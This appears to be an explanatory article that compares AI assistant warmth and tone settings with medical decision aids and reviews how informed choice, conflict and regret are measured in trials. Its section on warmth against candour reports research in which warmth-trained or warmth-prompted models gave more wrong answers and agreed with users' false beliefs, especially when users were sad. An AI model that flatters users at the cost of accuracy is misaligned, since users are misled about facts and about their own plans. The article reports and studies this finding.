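# How offering users a menu of AI behaviour trade-offs affects the quality of their choices

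## AI behaviour settings and how the quality of a choice is measured

The makers of AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini let users change how warm the assistant sounds, how long its answers are and how bluntly it gives feedback. A behaviour setting is a control of this kind that carries over from one conversation to the next. Some behaviour settings only change how an answer looks, but others may involve a value trade-off, where getting more of one valued thing means getting less of another. For instance, a user who makes her assistant warmer may end up with one that is slower to tell her she is wrong.

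Medicine has dealt with similar choices for decades. A patient choosing between surgery and tablets gives something up either way. Researchers have run many randomised trials (experiments that assign people to groups by chance) of tools meant to help patients choose well, but they first had to decide what choosing well means and how to measure it.

### What users can set

ChatGPT has the most detailed menu. Under "Base style and tone", OpenAI offers Default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users can also adjust individual characteristics: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. According to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, each can be set to More, Default or Less, and the choice applies to the current chat and to new ones. These settings work on top of the base style, so a user can pick Candid and still ask for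 More warmth.

OpenAI added these controls in December 2025. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) linked them to an outcry earlier that year, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and users found the new model less friendly.

Claude and Gemini rely more on free text. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* describes an account-wide box for general preferences, instructions that apply within one project, and "styles", which change tone and format. Anthropic introduced styles in 2024, in *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style*, with presets such as Formal and Concise. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can write facts and preferences for Gemini to remember. They write separate instructions for Gemini in Gmail and Docs, such as a preferred tone, as described in Google's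 *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions*. In mid-2026, neither company's help pages described a More-or-Less control for warmth. Users of either assistant can explicitly ask for candour, but they have to think of it themselves.

Most of these settings are matters of style. Someone who dislikes emojis can turn them down and lose nothing. Length is less clearly a matter of style, because a shorter answer can leave things out. Warmth is the hardest to classify. OpenAI treats it as style and tells users that the characteristics don't change ChatGPT's capabilities.

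OpenAI's sample answers give mixed evidence on whether these settings change an answer's content as well as its tone. When a user asks whether she is overthinking an unanswered message, the Friendly and Candid samples both reply that she probably is. The samples for the Warmth control, which give tips for a job interview, differ in content as well as tone. The less warm one recommends researching the company, practising answers, preparing examples, bringing questions and confirming logistics. The warmer one opens with encouragement and gives only three tips, which don't include researching the company. This is weak evidence because it is a single made-up example, but OpenAI does promise "the same response length and completeness" for Less warmth and not for More.

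### Warmth against candour

Candour here means telling people things they would prefer not to hear. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Nature*) provides the best evidence that warmth can reduce candour. The researchers told GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations with people sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five language models (the programs underneath AI assistants) on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers: trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions.

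The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The rise was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) When the user also stated a false belief, for example that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points, also above the average rise. Sad users are presumably also among the most likely to want a warm assistant.

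Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' errors. To test whether any extra training does damage, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Those models did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models gave shorter replies, but errors still rose by 6.99 points after adjusting for length. The warm models had not become generally less able either. They scored about the same as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in knowledge for the smallest model, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

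A user who picks More warmth does not retrain the model. OpenAI's help page does not explain how the control works, but it most likely adds an instruction to each conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues tested something similar by giving three of the models a system prompt, a standing text that the model reads before the user's message, asking for warmth. The trade-off appeared again, though it was smaller and less consistent across models and tasks than after training. When the question contained a false belief, performance still fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

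The effect probably runs in the same direction for a setting like ChatGPT's Warmth control, but its size there is unknown. The five models date from 2024, and today's assistants are far more capable. The team submitted the paper in August 2025, four months before the Warmth control existed. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of candour, because an assistant could get every fact right and still not tell a user that their business plan is weak. The false-belief questions come closest to testing candour, since a correct answer requires contradicting the user. Ibrahim and colleagues also report early evidence that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

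Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the tension between warmth and honesty is real, because people soften hard truths to keep the peace and models learn from what people write. But they do not claim that every way of making a model warm makes it less honest, so the trade-off may be avoidable. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. If this worked, warmth would be only a matter of style.

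### Terms from medicine

Doctors call a decision preference-sensitive when more than one option is medically reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient cares about. In early breast cancer, removing the tumour and giving radiotherapy leads to about the same survival as removing the breast, so the best choice depends on how much a woman minds losing the breast or having weeks of radiotherapy. Treatment for bacterial meningitis is not preference-sensitive, because the patient needs antibiotics whatever she prefers.

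The trade-off between warmth and candour is only partly preference-sensitive. Someone showing an assistant their first poem may reasonably want encouragement more than criticism, but hardly anyone wants a wrong answer about a drug dose, however kindly it is put. Users should decide whether to give up bluntness for warmth. If warmth makes answers less accurate, however, the solution is a better model, which a menu can't provide.

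A decision aid is a tool for choices where the best option depends on what the person values. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) pools 209 trials that compare decision aids with usual care, which can mean general information, material on an unrelated topic, or nothing. Under the review's minimum definition, a decision aid states the decision, gives evidence on the options with their benefits and harms, and helps people work out what matters to them. ChatGPT's menu doesn't meet this minimum, because it names and describes the options but lists no harms and doesn't help users weigh the trade-offs.

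An option grid is a shorter tool, a one-page table that compares the options on the questions people ask most. A grid for the warmth setting might have a row headed "Will it tell me when I'm wrong?", with separate answers for More, Default and Less.

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does not choose another. ChatGPT's menu labels this option "Default". In an active choice, no option is pre-selected and the person must pick one. An assistant with active choice would ask every new user how warm it should be and wait for an answer. A default saves people the effort of answering, but if a user still has the default setting, nobody can tell from the setting alone whether they wanted it or never looked at the options.

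### Scoring a choice

Many researchers build on the idea that an informed choice is based on relevant knowledge, fits the person's values, and is reflected in what the person does. But in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026) examined 16 systematic reviews covering more than 450 studies and found no consensus on how to define or measure informed choice.

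To illustrate the main measures, suppose a user named Ruth is planning to open a bakery and asks her AI assistant for feedback on the plan. She has set warmth to More and likes the result, but this setting also makes her assistant somewhat less candid.

The simplest measure is a knowledge score, the percentage of factual questions a person answers correctly. In the mammography trial *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, seven questions covered points such as whether a positive result is a diagnosis and whether screening leads to overtreatment. In the Dutch cohort study *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, pregnant women judged six statements true or false. "I do not know" counted as wrong, and four correct answers counted as good knowledge.

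Ruth's test might have these six statements:

1. The setting carries over to new chats. (True)
2. The setting changes the assistant's safety rules. (False)
3. Training for warmth raised models' error rates. (True)
4. Warm models agreed more often with users' false beliefs. (True)
5. The extra errors were most frequent when users were sad. (True)
6. Instructing a model to be warm never affects its accuracy. (False)

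Ruth believes that warmth changes only the tone. She gets only the first two of the six questions right, so she scores 2 ÷ 6 × 100 = 33 and fails. The score means little outside this test. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, which covers 86 studies, counts 59 instruments for measuring patients' knowledge, 36 of which researchers had created for the study in which they used them. Only 13 of the studies reported whether people's choices agreed with their values.

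Ranking is one way to score that agreement. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, people considered a hypothetical choice between surgery and a form of radiotherapy, and ranked what mattered to them. The researchers used each person's top-ranked item to infer which treatment they should prefer. If that item was a high chance of survival, they used the next one down. They scored a match with values as 1 and a mismatch as 0. Ruth ranks "tells me when my plan has a hole in it" above "sounds kind", which points to Default or Less. She chose More, so she would score 0 by this method.

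This method is crude because a ranking ignores amounts. Suppose Ruth gives candour a weight of 55 and kindness 45, and the More setting adds ten units of kindness while removing two of candour. She would gain 45 × 10 = 450 and lose 55 × 2 = 110, so More would be the right setting for her, but she would still score 0 under the ranking. To do better, a researcher would need to know how much candour the setting removes, and OpenAI's help page doesn't give that figure for ChatGPT's Warmth control.

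The psychologist Theresa Marteau and colleagues devised the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which combines knowledge, attitude and uptake (whether the person took the option). Researchers classify knowledge as good or poor, attitude as positive or negative, and uptake as yes or no. A choice counts as informed in two of the eight possible combinations, when a person with good knowledge either has a positive attitude towards the option and takes it, or has a negative attitude and declines it.

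To measure attitude, the Dutch researchers asked women to rate the scan on four five-point scales between opposites, such as negative to positive and frightening to not frightening. Totals run from 4 to 20. A total above 14 counts as positive and one below 10 as negative. Ruth rates her setting 5, 5, 4 and 4, a total of 18, and she has switched it on, so her attitude and behaviour agree. Her choice still counts as uninformed because her knowledge is poor.

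The ranking and the Multidimensional Measure therefore give different results on whether Ruth's choice fits her values. The attitude score reflects only that she likes the warm setting, while the ranking also reflects what she would least like to give up, which is more relevant when the choice is a trade-off.

The result also depends on the cut-off researchers choose. If the pass mark were two out of six, Ruth's choice would count as informed with the same answers. The mammography researchers acknowledge that their results depend on such cut-offs. In *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, a Danish team avoided the problem by keeping knowledge and attitude as continuous scores.

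### Measuring how the choice feels

Two other common measures record the person's own view of the decision. O'Connor (1993), in her *User Manual* for the Decisional Conflict Scale, gives 16 statements, each with a score from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The total score is the sum divided by 16 and multiplied by 25, so it runs from 0, no conflict, to 100. The five subscores work the same way, each with its own number of items as the divisor. Ruth's answers could look like this:

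| Subscale | One of its statements | Ruth's item scores | Subscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed (items 1–3) | "I know the risks and side effects of each option" | 1, 1, 1 | 25 |
| Values clarity (4–6) | "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me" | 1, 1, 1 | 25 |
| Support (7–9) | "I am choosing without pressure from others" | 1, 0, 1 | 16.7 |
| Uncertainty (10–12) | "I feel sure about what to choose" | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
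| Effective decision (13–16) | "I am satisfied with my decision" | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 12.5 |

Ruth's answers to the 16 items add up to 10, which gives a score of 10 ÷ 16 × 25 = 15.6. According to O'Connor, people who score below 25 tend to carry out their decisions, while those above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure. Ruth's score is well below 25. She strongly agrees that she is satisfied and agrees that she knows the risks, although she has just failed a test on them. The "informed" subscale measures how informed people feel, and a person who has never heard of a drawback can feel very well informed. If someone explained the trade-off to Ruth, her conflict score might well go up while her knowledge improved.

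People complete the Decision Regret Scale later, after they have lived with the choice for a while. They rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016) explain the scoring in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*. The scorer subtracts 1 from each answer, multiplies by 25, reverses statements 2 and 4, and averages the five results.

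| Statement | Ruth's answer | After conversion | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It was the right decision | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. I regret the choice that was made | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 3. I would make the same choice again (shortened) | 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 4. The choice did me a lot of harm | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 5. The decision was a wise one | 2 | 25 | 25 |

Ruth's scores add up to 50, an average of 10. The reversal is needed because agreeing with statement 2 means regret, while agreeing with statement 1 means the opposite. The scoring line in the PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a protocol for health researchers, leaves out both the reversal and the averaging. Following it literally would give Ruth 250 on a scale that ends at 100.

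Becerra-Perez and colleagues treat a regret score of 0 as no regret, 5 to 25 as mild and 30 or more as moderate to strong, but they note that researchers have no agreed cut-off. Their 258 Canadian primary care patients averaged 11.7, so Ruth's 10 is close to average. People with higher conflict scores also tend to have higher regret scores. In that sample, 22% of patients with a conflict score of 25 or more had moderate to strong regret two weeks later, compared with 9% of those with lower scores.

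Ruth is satisfied, confident and has almost no regret, even though she failed the knowledge test and her setting works against the priority she ranked first. She cannot regret missing criticism when she does not know she missed it. Patients usually find out when an operation goes badly, but a user whose assistant agrees with a flawed plan may never connect the outcome with a setting she changed months ago.

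The regret scale is also an awkward fit for behaviour settings. The PhenX protocol recommends it for a single, discrete decision and describes it as poorly suited to an ongoing process. Switching warmth to More is a single act, but its effects come in small amounts over hundreds of conversations, and the user can undo it at any time. A researcher would have to pick a moment to ask about regret, and the answer could depend heavily on the timing. For example, if a friend read the bakery plan and pointed out that the rent is more than the shop could ever earn, Ruth might then answer 4, 2, 4, 3 and 4 to the same five statements, for a regret score of 70.

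## Trials of patient decision aids: knowledge, fit with values and regret

Decision aids teach people about their options and leave them feeling better informed. The evidence that they lead people to choices that fit their values is weaker, and they make no detectable difference to regret. Most of this evidence comes from the 2024 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, which covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants.

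The trials covered 71 decisions. Treatments for heart and circulatory disease were the most common subject (22 trials), followed by screening for colorectal cancer (17), screening for prostate cancer (15) and treatment of breast cancer (15). The aids were pamphlets, videos or websites, and people in the comparison groups got usual care.

### The pooled results

For each outcome, the reviewers calculated a weighted average of the differences between the two groups in the trials that measured it. The 95% interval gives the range of plausible values for the true average. A certainty rating of "high" means that further research is very unlikely to change the reviewers' confidence in the result, while "moderate" means that it probably would.

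| Outcome | Decision aid compared with usual care (95% interval) | Trials | People | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | 9,377 | Moderate |
| Knowledge, 0–100 | 11.90 points higher (10.60 to 13.19) | 107 | 25,492 | High |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | 7,796 | High |
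| Feeling uninformed, 0–100 | 10.02 points lower (7.74 to 12.31) | 58 | 12,104 | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values, 0–100 | 7.86 points lower (6.02 to 9.69) | 55 | 11,880 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | 4,348 | High |
| Decision regret, 0–100 | 1.23 points lower (3.05 lower to 0.59 higher) | 22 | 3,707 | High |

The knowledge result is the most solid. The 2017 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, which covered 105 trials, found that people with usual care got 57% of the questions right on average, with a range of 27% to 85% across trials. An extra 12 points would raise the average to about 69%. On a six-question test like the one Ruth failed, 12 points is less than one more right answer, so an average gain would not lift her from two correct answers to the pass mark of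 four. She might gain more than average, because she starts low and an aid could tell her directly how warmth affects accuracy.

A person has an accurate view of the risks when their estimate of how likely an outcome is matches the evidence for similar people. In the 2017 edition, 27% of people with usual care had an accurate view, and a rate 1.94 times as high would be 52%. For Ruth, it would mean knowing that training for warmth added about seven errors per hundred questions in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

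The changes in feeling are modest for an individual. Moving one answer by one step shifts the score on the subscale for feeling informed by about 8 points, so a fall of 10 points is a little more than one step on one statement.

Aids also made people less likely to leave the decision to their clinician. If 23% of patients do so with usual care, as in the 2017 edition, the pooled ratio implies that about 16% would with an aid. In that edition, aids increased the share of patients who made the decision themselves (risk ratio 1.28, interval 1.05 to 1.55) but hardly changed the share who decided jointly with the clinician (0.95, interval 0.83 to 1.10).

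Decision aids added little time to consultations. When patients used the aid before seeing the clinician, the consultation was 2.97 minutes shorter on average, but the confidence interval runs from 7.84 minutes shorter to 1.90 minutes longer (only five trials, 420 people). When they used it during the consultation, the consultation was 1.50 minutes longer on average (0.79 to 2.20; eight trials, 2,702 people).

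Learning more did not always lead people to choose differently. In the 2017 edition, aids reduced the number of men who chose a blood test for prostate cancer (0.88, interval 0.80 to 0.98) and increased the number of people with diabetes who started a new medicine (1.65, interval 1.06 to 2.56). They probably also reduced major elective surgery (0.86, interval 0.75 to 1.00). For most other decisions, including prenatal tests, chemotherapy and birth control, the two groups made similar choices. A person who learns about the alternatives may have good reason to stay with the original choice, so the number of people who switch is a poor measure of whether an aid works.

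### What a risk ratio of 1.75 means

A risk ratio is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by its rate in the other. Here the "risk" is a desirable outcome, an informed choice that fits the person's values. For a given ratio, the number of additional people who make such a choice depends on how many would have done so without the aid.

| Rate with usual care | Rate with an aid, if the ratio is 1.75 | Extra people per 100 |
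|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5% | 7.5 |
| 20% | 35% | 15 |
| 30% | 52.5% | 22.5 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 37.5 |
| 60% | 105% | impossible |

The 30% row is the most realistic, since the average usual-care rate in the 2017 edition was 28.9%. At that starting rate, about half of the people who use a decision aid still fail to make an informed choice that fits their values. Given the interval around the ratio, the share who do make such a choice could be anywhere from 43% to 64%.

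The last row shows that the ratio can't be the same everywhere. *Choosing Treatments Congruent with Values* (Munro, Stacey and colleagues, 2015) found usual-care rates between 12.2% and 67% in the trials from an earlier edition of the Cochrane review. Applying a ratio of 1.75 to 67% would give 117%, so the relative gain must be smaller where most people already choose well.

In the 11 trials of patient decision aids that gave figures, 49.5% of people with an aid chose in line with their values, compared with 38.2% of people with usual care. This is a difference of about 11 people in every 100, and a ratio of about 1.3. Only 4 of the 18 trials that measured this outcome found a statistically significant difference.

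### Whether choices fit people's values

The main purpose of a decision aid is to help people choose what suits them, but only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to the pooled result for this outcome. Cochrane's public summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, gives this as the reason for rating the certainty of the evidence as moderate. If researchers were more likely to measure or report the outcome when they expected the aid to improve it, the pooled figure is too high.

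The gap exists partly because the outcome is laborious to measure. A researcher needs to know what each person understands, values and finally chooses, and the questions about values have to suit the particular decision. In 2017, when the Cochrane reviewers had ten trials to pool, they rated the evidence on values as low and gave the lack of an accepted measure as one reason.

Those ten trials used three different measures. Eight used the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which requires good knowledge and a choice in line with the person's attitude. One required a knowledge score of at least 60% and a choice that matched three ratings of what mattered to the person. The other required a score of at least 66% and used a regression, a statistical model, to test whether people's values predicted their choices across the whole group. A regression can show that people who care most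 about avoiding surgery tend to avoid it, but it doesn't classify any one person's choice as good or bad. Two of the ten trials recorded only what people said they would prefer, while the other eight recorded what they did.

Six more trials measured whether choices matched values but left knowledge out. The 2017 edition reports no difference between decision aids and usual care in these trials, which could undermine the pooled figure. Aids may raise the score for informed choice by raising knowledge, without bringing choices any closer to values.

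Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose 70% of people choose in line with their attitude, whether or not they have an aid. With usual care 40% of people pass the knowledge test, and with an aid 70% pass. If passing the test is unrelated to choosing in line with one's attitude, 28% of the usual-care group (0.7 × 0.4) and 49% of the aid group (0.7 × 0.7) count as making an informed choice. The risk ratio is 49 ÷ 28 = 1.75, the same as the Cochrane figure, although the aid has not increased the share of people whose choice fits their values.

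The same thing could happen to Ruth. Suppose she reads a decision aid about the warmth setting, gets all six questions right and leaves warmth on More. Her attitude towards the setting is still positive, so her choice now counts as informed on the Multidimensional Measure. But she still ranks candour above kindness, so by the ranking method her choice fits her values as poorly as before.

One reasonable reply to this criticism is that an attitude formed without knowing the drawbacks is a weak standard for judging a choice, so it makes sense to require knowledge as well. If Ruth knows what she is giving up and still wants a warm assistant, her choice is better founded than it was, even though the setting is the same. Another is that the six trials are weak evidence against an effect. The reviewers could not pool them because of how their results were reported, and there are hints of a benefit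 in two of them. In one, people with the aid moved faster towards choices that matched their values immediately after using it. In another, on the blood test for prostate cancer, among men who had used the aid, those who declined the test were less worried about the disease than those who asked for it. Men with usual care were about equally worried whichever they chose, so the aid may have helped men to act on their own level of concern.

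More trials could settle the matter by reporting knowledge and fit with values both separately and together, but few studies do. Sprosen and colleagues summarise two reviews of how researchers measure the fit between values and choices. In the earlier review, 27% of studies also assessed knowledge, and only 4% assessed whether the decision as a whole was informed. In the later review, the figures were 49% and 20%.

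The kind of decision matters too. *Choosing treatment and screening options congruent with values* (Munro, Stacey and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of their analysis, reports its positive result for screening. Eight trials that used the Multidimensional Measure gave a pooled risk ratio of 1.48 (interval 1.01 to 2.16). Three trials that used other methods showed no significant effect when pooled. Screening is a yes-or-no offer, and a single attitude score suits it fairly well. A choice between two treatments, or between warmth and candour, requires people to weigh one good thing against another, and there is much less evidence that decision aids improve that kind of choice.

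### Why regret barely changes

Researchers measure regret because they assume that people who make an informed decision will be happier with it later. The 22 trials in the 2024 review give that assumption little support. Average regret was 1.23 points lower with a decision aid, and the confidence interval includes zero.

Changing one answer by one step on the five-item regret scale moves the score by 5 points, so even the largest fall in the interval, 3.05 points, is less than one step on one item. But an average can hide larger effects on a few people. If one patient in ten had a score 30 points lower and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 3 points, which is just inside the interval.

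Satisfaction shows a similar pattern. Of the 19 trials in the 2017 edition that measured satisfaction with the choice, 4 found it higher with an aid and 15 found no significant difference. Among trials with comparable scales, the typical score was 82.5 out of 100 with an aid and 80.0 with usual care, so most people were satisfied either way.

Regret, likewise, is usually low already. Across 44 studies of real health decisions it averaged 16.5 out of 100, and half of those studies had an average of 14.3 or less. This leaves little room for a decision aid to lower regret by many points, but it explains only why the effect isn't large. If the usual-care patients in the 22 trials were near the average of 16.5, an aid that removed a quarter of their regret would have lowered the score by about 4 points. The interval rules out a reduction of that size, but not a reduction of a tenth.

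Some groups have far more regret, and trials among them would be a better test of whether decision aids reduce it. In *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret in Canada* (2025), 1,373 people rated their regret about their most difficult decision about pain care. Their scores averaged 28.8, and half had a score the researchers considered important. Asking about the most difficult decision probably raised the scores. Colorectal cancer patients on chemotherapy averaged 52.5 in *Relationships among social support, decision self-efficacy, and decision regret in colorectal chemotherapy cancer patients* (2026). Both studies are surveys, so they show that these groups have regret to reduce but not that a decision aid would reduce it.

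Researchers may also have asked about regret too soon. Trials typically measure it weeks or months after the decision, and *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* had its last follow-up at three months. A woman who has a mammogram may not find out for years whether screening helped her or led to treatment she didn't need. One result in the 2017 edition supports this explanation. Seven trials measured regret, and only one found less of it with a decision aid. That trial involved women choosing breast cancer surgery, and the difference appeared at 4 and 10 months. But one positive result out of seven could easily be chance.

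Ruth's regret score also depended on when it was measured. It was 10 while she was happy with her assistant and 70 after a friend found the flaw in her bakery plan. A decision aid might raise her early score by telling her what she is giving up, and lower her later one by sparing her the surprise. A trial that measured regret only once would miss one of these effects.

The last explanation is that regret depends more on how things turn out than on how the person decided. Two patients can weigh the same operation equally carefully, and the one who has a bad complication is more likely to regret it. Studies that follow patients find more regret among those whose physical health is poor afterwards. They also find more among people who were anxious or conflicted about the decision, as Becerra-Perez and colleagues did in primary care.

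Decision aids reduce conflict, so they should also reduce regret if conflict causes it. In the 2017 edition, overall conflict scores fell by 7.22 points (interval 5.31 to 9.12), but regret barely changed. This suggests that conflict and regret may occur together for some other reason, such as a hard decision or an anxious temperament. The trials don't rule out a weak causal link, though. If each point of conflict added a fifth of a point of regret, a 7-point fall in conflict would lower regret by only 1.4 points, close to what the trials found.

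Low starting regret and the influence of outcomes probably both contribute. Testing the influence of outcomes properly would require recording whether patients got the results they had hoped for and avoided the ones they feared, which none of the 105 trials in the 2017 edition did.

All three explanations bear on AI settings, but a user can reverse a setting, unlike an operation. Sprosen and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether a common satisfaction scale is relevant to decisions that are easy to reverse. The same doubt applies to regret, since a user who dislikes her assistant's tone can change it.

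### How far to trust the trials

Participants usually know whether they have received a decision aid. The 2024 reviewers could not judge how well participants and staff had been kept from knowing who was in which group in 161 of the 209 trials, because the trials were poorly reported. Knowing the group matters most for self-reported outcomes. Someone who has just worked through a booklet may say she feels informed partly because she knows the booklet was meant to inform her. Knowledge tests are much less vulnerable to this bias, because wanting to please the researchers doesn't help anyone answer a factual question.

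Knowledge tests have a different weakness. The 2017 edition states that the trials based their tests on information in the decision aid. Many people in the comparison group had never seen that material, so the aid group would be expected to do better. The usual defence of such tests assumes that a good aid contains the facts that patients need, which depends on who chose them. Sprosen and colleagues cite a surgical trial in which 88% of patients wanted to know how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but only 62% wanted the technical details. A test full of technical details would therefore measure knowledge that many patients don't want.

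Usual care is also a weak comparison. Some comparison groups got nothing, or information on an unrelated topic, while in the German mammography trial they got the standard brochure that comes with the invitation. Comparing a decision aid with nothing can show that it is better than no help, but not that it is better than a plain fact sheet, or which part of it made the difference. In the 2017 edition, about 90% of the aids gave the probabilities of different outcomes, but only 57% included an explicit exercise for working out one's values. The reviewers had also removed 28 trials that compared detailed aids with simple ones.

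Poor reporting is harder to assess. In 100 of the trials, the 2024 reviewers could not tell whether researchers had left out unwelcome results, and in 34 they found a high risk of bias on at least one count. The 2017 edition is somewhat reassuring, because its results stayed the same overall after the reviewers excluded the 12 trials with a high risk of bias, and they found little sign that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. But excluding those trials does not address the larger number whose reports give too little detail to judge the risk.

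Some flaws in the trials would make decision aids look less effective than they are. In two trials in the 2017 edition, the same doctors saw patients from both groups before the researchers measured outcomes. Those doctors could have passed on ideas from the aid to patients who never saw it, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

The size of the benefit varied considerably from trial to trial. In 2017 the reviewers chose not to lower their certainty ratings for this as long as the results pointed in the same direction, so designers can't use even a "high" rating to predict how large an effect a new decision aid will have. They can safely expect a competent aid to improve knowledge, but the 12-point figure is an average over very different aids and decisions.

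Some of the average benefits also shrank between the 2017 and 2024 editions. The gain in knowledge fell from 13.27 points to 11.90, and the risk ratio for informed choices that fit people's values fell from 2.06 to 1.75. The later figures include many of the older trials, so the newer trials must on average have found smaller effects on both. Perhaps usual care has improved, or the early trials overestimated the benefits. However, the reduction in feeling uninformed grew slightly, from 9.28 points to 10.02.

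### Reviews since 2022

The Cochrane search ended in March 2022. Later reviews are narrower and include some of the same older trials, so they are not a fully independent check. The largest, *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction Among Patients With Cancer* (2026), pools 30 trials with 4,303 patients. Decision aids improved knowledge and reduced decisional conflict but did not improve satisfaction with the decision. The reviewers rated only nine of the trials as having a low risk of bias and noted that it is difficult to hide from patients whether they are using an aid.

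Newer evidence on decisional conflict in breast cancer is mixed. *Impact of Decision Aids for Shared Decision-Making for Patients with Early Stage Breast Cancer* (2026) reports a significant reduction in six of the seven studies that measured it. *Patient decision aids in breast surgery and breast reconstruction reduce decisional conflict* (2025) gives weaker support for a reduction than its title implies. Across eight studies with 708 patients, conflict scores averaged 3.08 points better with decision aids than with standard care, but the interval ran from 0.62 points worse to 6.79 points better, and only two studies found a significant benefit. The pooled average is a better guide to the size of the effect than a count of significant results, which ignores the size of each study and of the difference it found. The pooled average suggests a smaller benefit for these patients than the 7-point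 average across all decisions in the 2017 edition.

Online decision aids are the closest in form to a settings page. *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids for Postmastectomy Breast Reconstruction* (2024) covers seven trials with women deciding whether to have a breast rebuilt after its removal. The aids increased knowledge and satisfaction and reduced decisional conflict, but showed no effect on informed choice, regret or anxiety. Seven trials are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and none had follow-up surveys, so they could not have detected later regret.

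## Trials of option grids and other short comparison tools

Option grids are the clinical tool closest to a settings menu. In trials, grids and similar short tools led clinicians to involve patients more in decisions, and most also improved patients' knowledge. They usually didn't change the share of patients choosing each treatment.

### What a grid contains and how clinicians use it

Durand and Elwyn, who developed the Option Grid format, describe it as "a menu of treatment options" in an article for the Health Foundation, a British charity. The grid for knee osteoarthritis, which Kinsey, Firth and colleagues (2017), in *Patients' views on the use of an Option Grid for knee osteoarthritis*, reproduce in full, compares three treatments on six questions. This shortened version covers four of them:

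| Question | Painkillers | Steroid injections | Knee replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it reduce my pain? | Tablets like ibuprofen work for 50 in 100 people | Some people get good relief | About 90 in 100 people report relief of most or all pain |
| What are the risks? | Constipation (codeine); stomach bleeding (long use of anti-inflammatories) | Small risk of cartilage damage if frequent | Wound infection in 5 in 100 people, leg clots in 2 in 100 |
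| How soon will I feel better? | Within a few days | Within a week or so | Full recovery takes 6 to 12 months |
| Will I need more treatment? | Possibly, if things don't improve | Relief lasts about a month; no more than 4 injections a year | Most replacements can last 15 years |

A patient who reads along the row on risks sees the drawbacks of all three treatments together. But the grid has no exercise to help patients work out what matters to them, so that part depends on the conversation. Durand and Elwyn give clinicians five steps:

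1. Explain that the page summarises the reasonable options and answers questions patients often ask.
2. Check whether the patient wants to read it or would rather hear the options explained.
3. Hand over the grid with a pen, so the patient can write questions and mark what matters most.
4. Leave up to three minutes for reading, and do something else meanwhile so the patient doesn't feel watched.
5. Discuss the options, answer questions and let the patient take the page home.

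### Trials of option grids

Elwyn, Pickles and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting shared decision making using an Option Grid for osteoarthritis*, tested the knee grid with six physiotherapists in Oldham, England. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which clinicians start using a tool at different times and researchers compare their visits before and after. Each physiotherapist saw six patients in the usual way, had half an hour of training, and then saw six more with the grid, for a total of 72 patients.

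The researchers scored recordings of the visits on the OPTION scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the clinician involves the patient in the decision. The average rose by 8.4 points (95% interval 4.4 to 12.2) from a low base of 29.4. Patients also scored 0.9 points higher on a five-point knowledge test (0.3 to 1.5), and visits took no longer than before. Pickles, Elwyn and colleagues report in a conference summary of the trial, *Evaluating the impact of using an Option Grid for osteoarthritis*, that patients' health literacy and neighbourhood deprivation made no difference to how much the physiotherapists involved them. However, the trial had so few patients that it could easily have missed a modest difference.

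*What Matters Most* (Durand, Yen and colleagues, 2021) was a larger trial with patients choosing between removal of a breast tumour and removal of the whole breast. Sixteen surgeons at four US cancer centres were randomly assigned to use a one-page text grid, use a four-page picture grid or give usual care. The picture grid was based on the same evidence as the text grid, but had images, simpler wording and a prompt to discuss costs. Of the 571 patients, 66 had surgeons assigned to the text grid, 248 to the picture grid and 257 to usual care.

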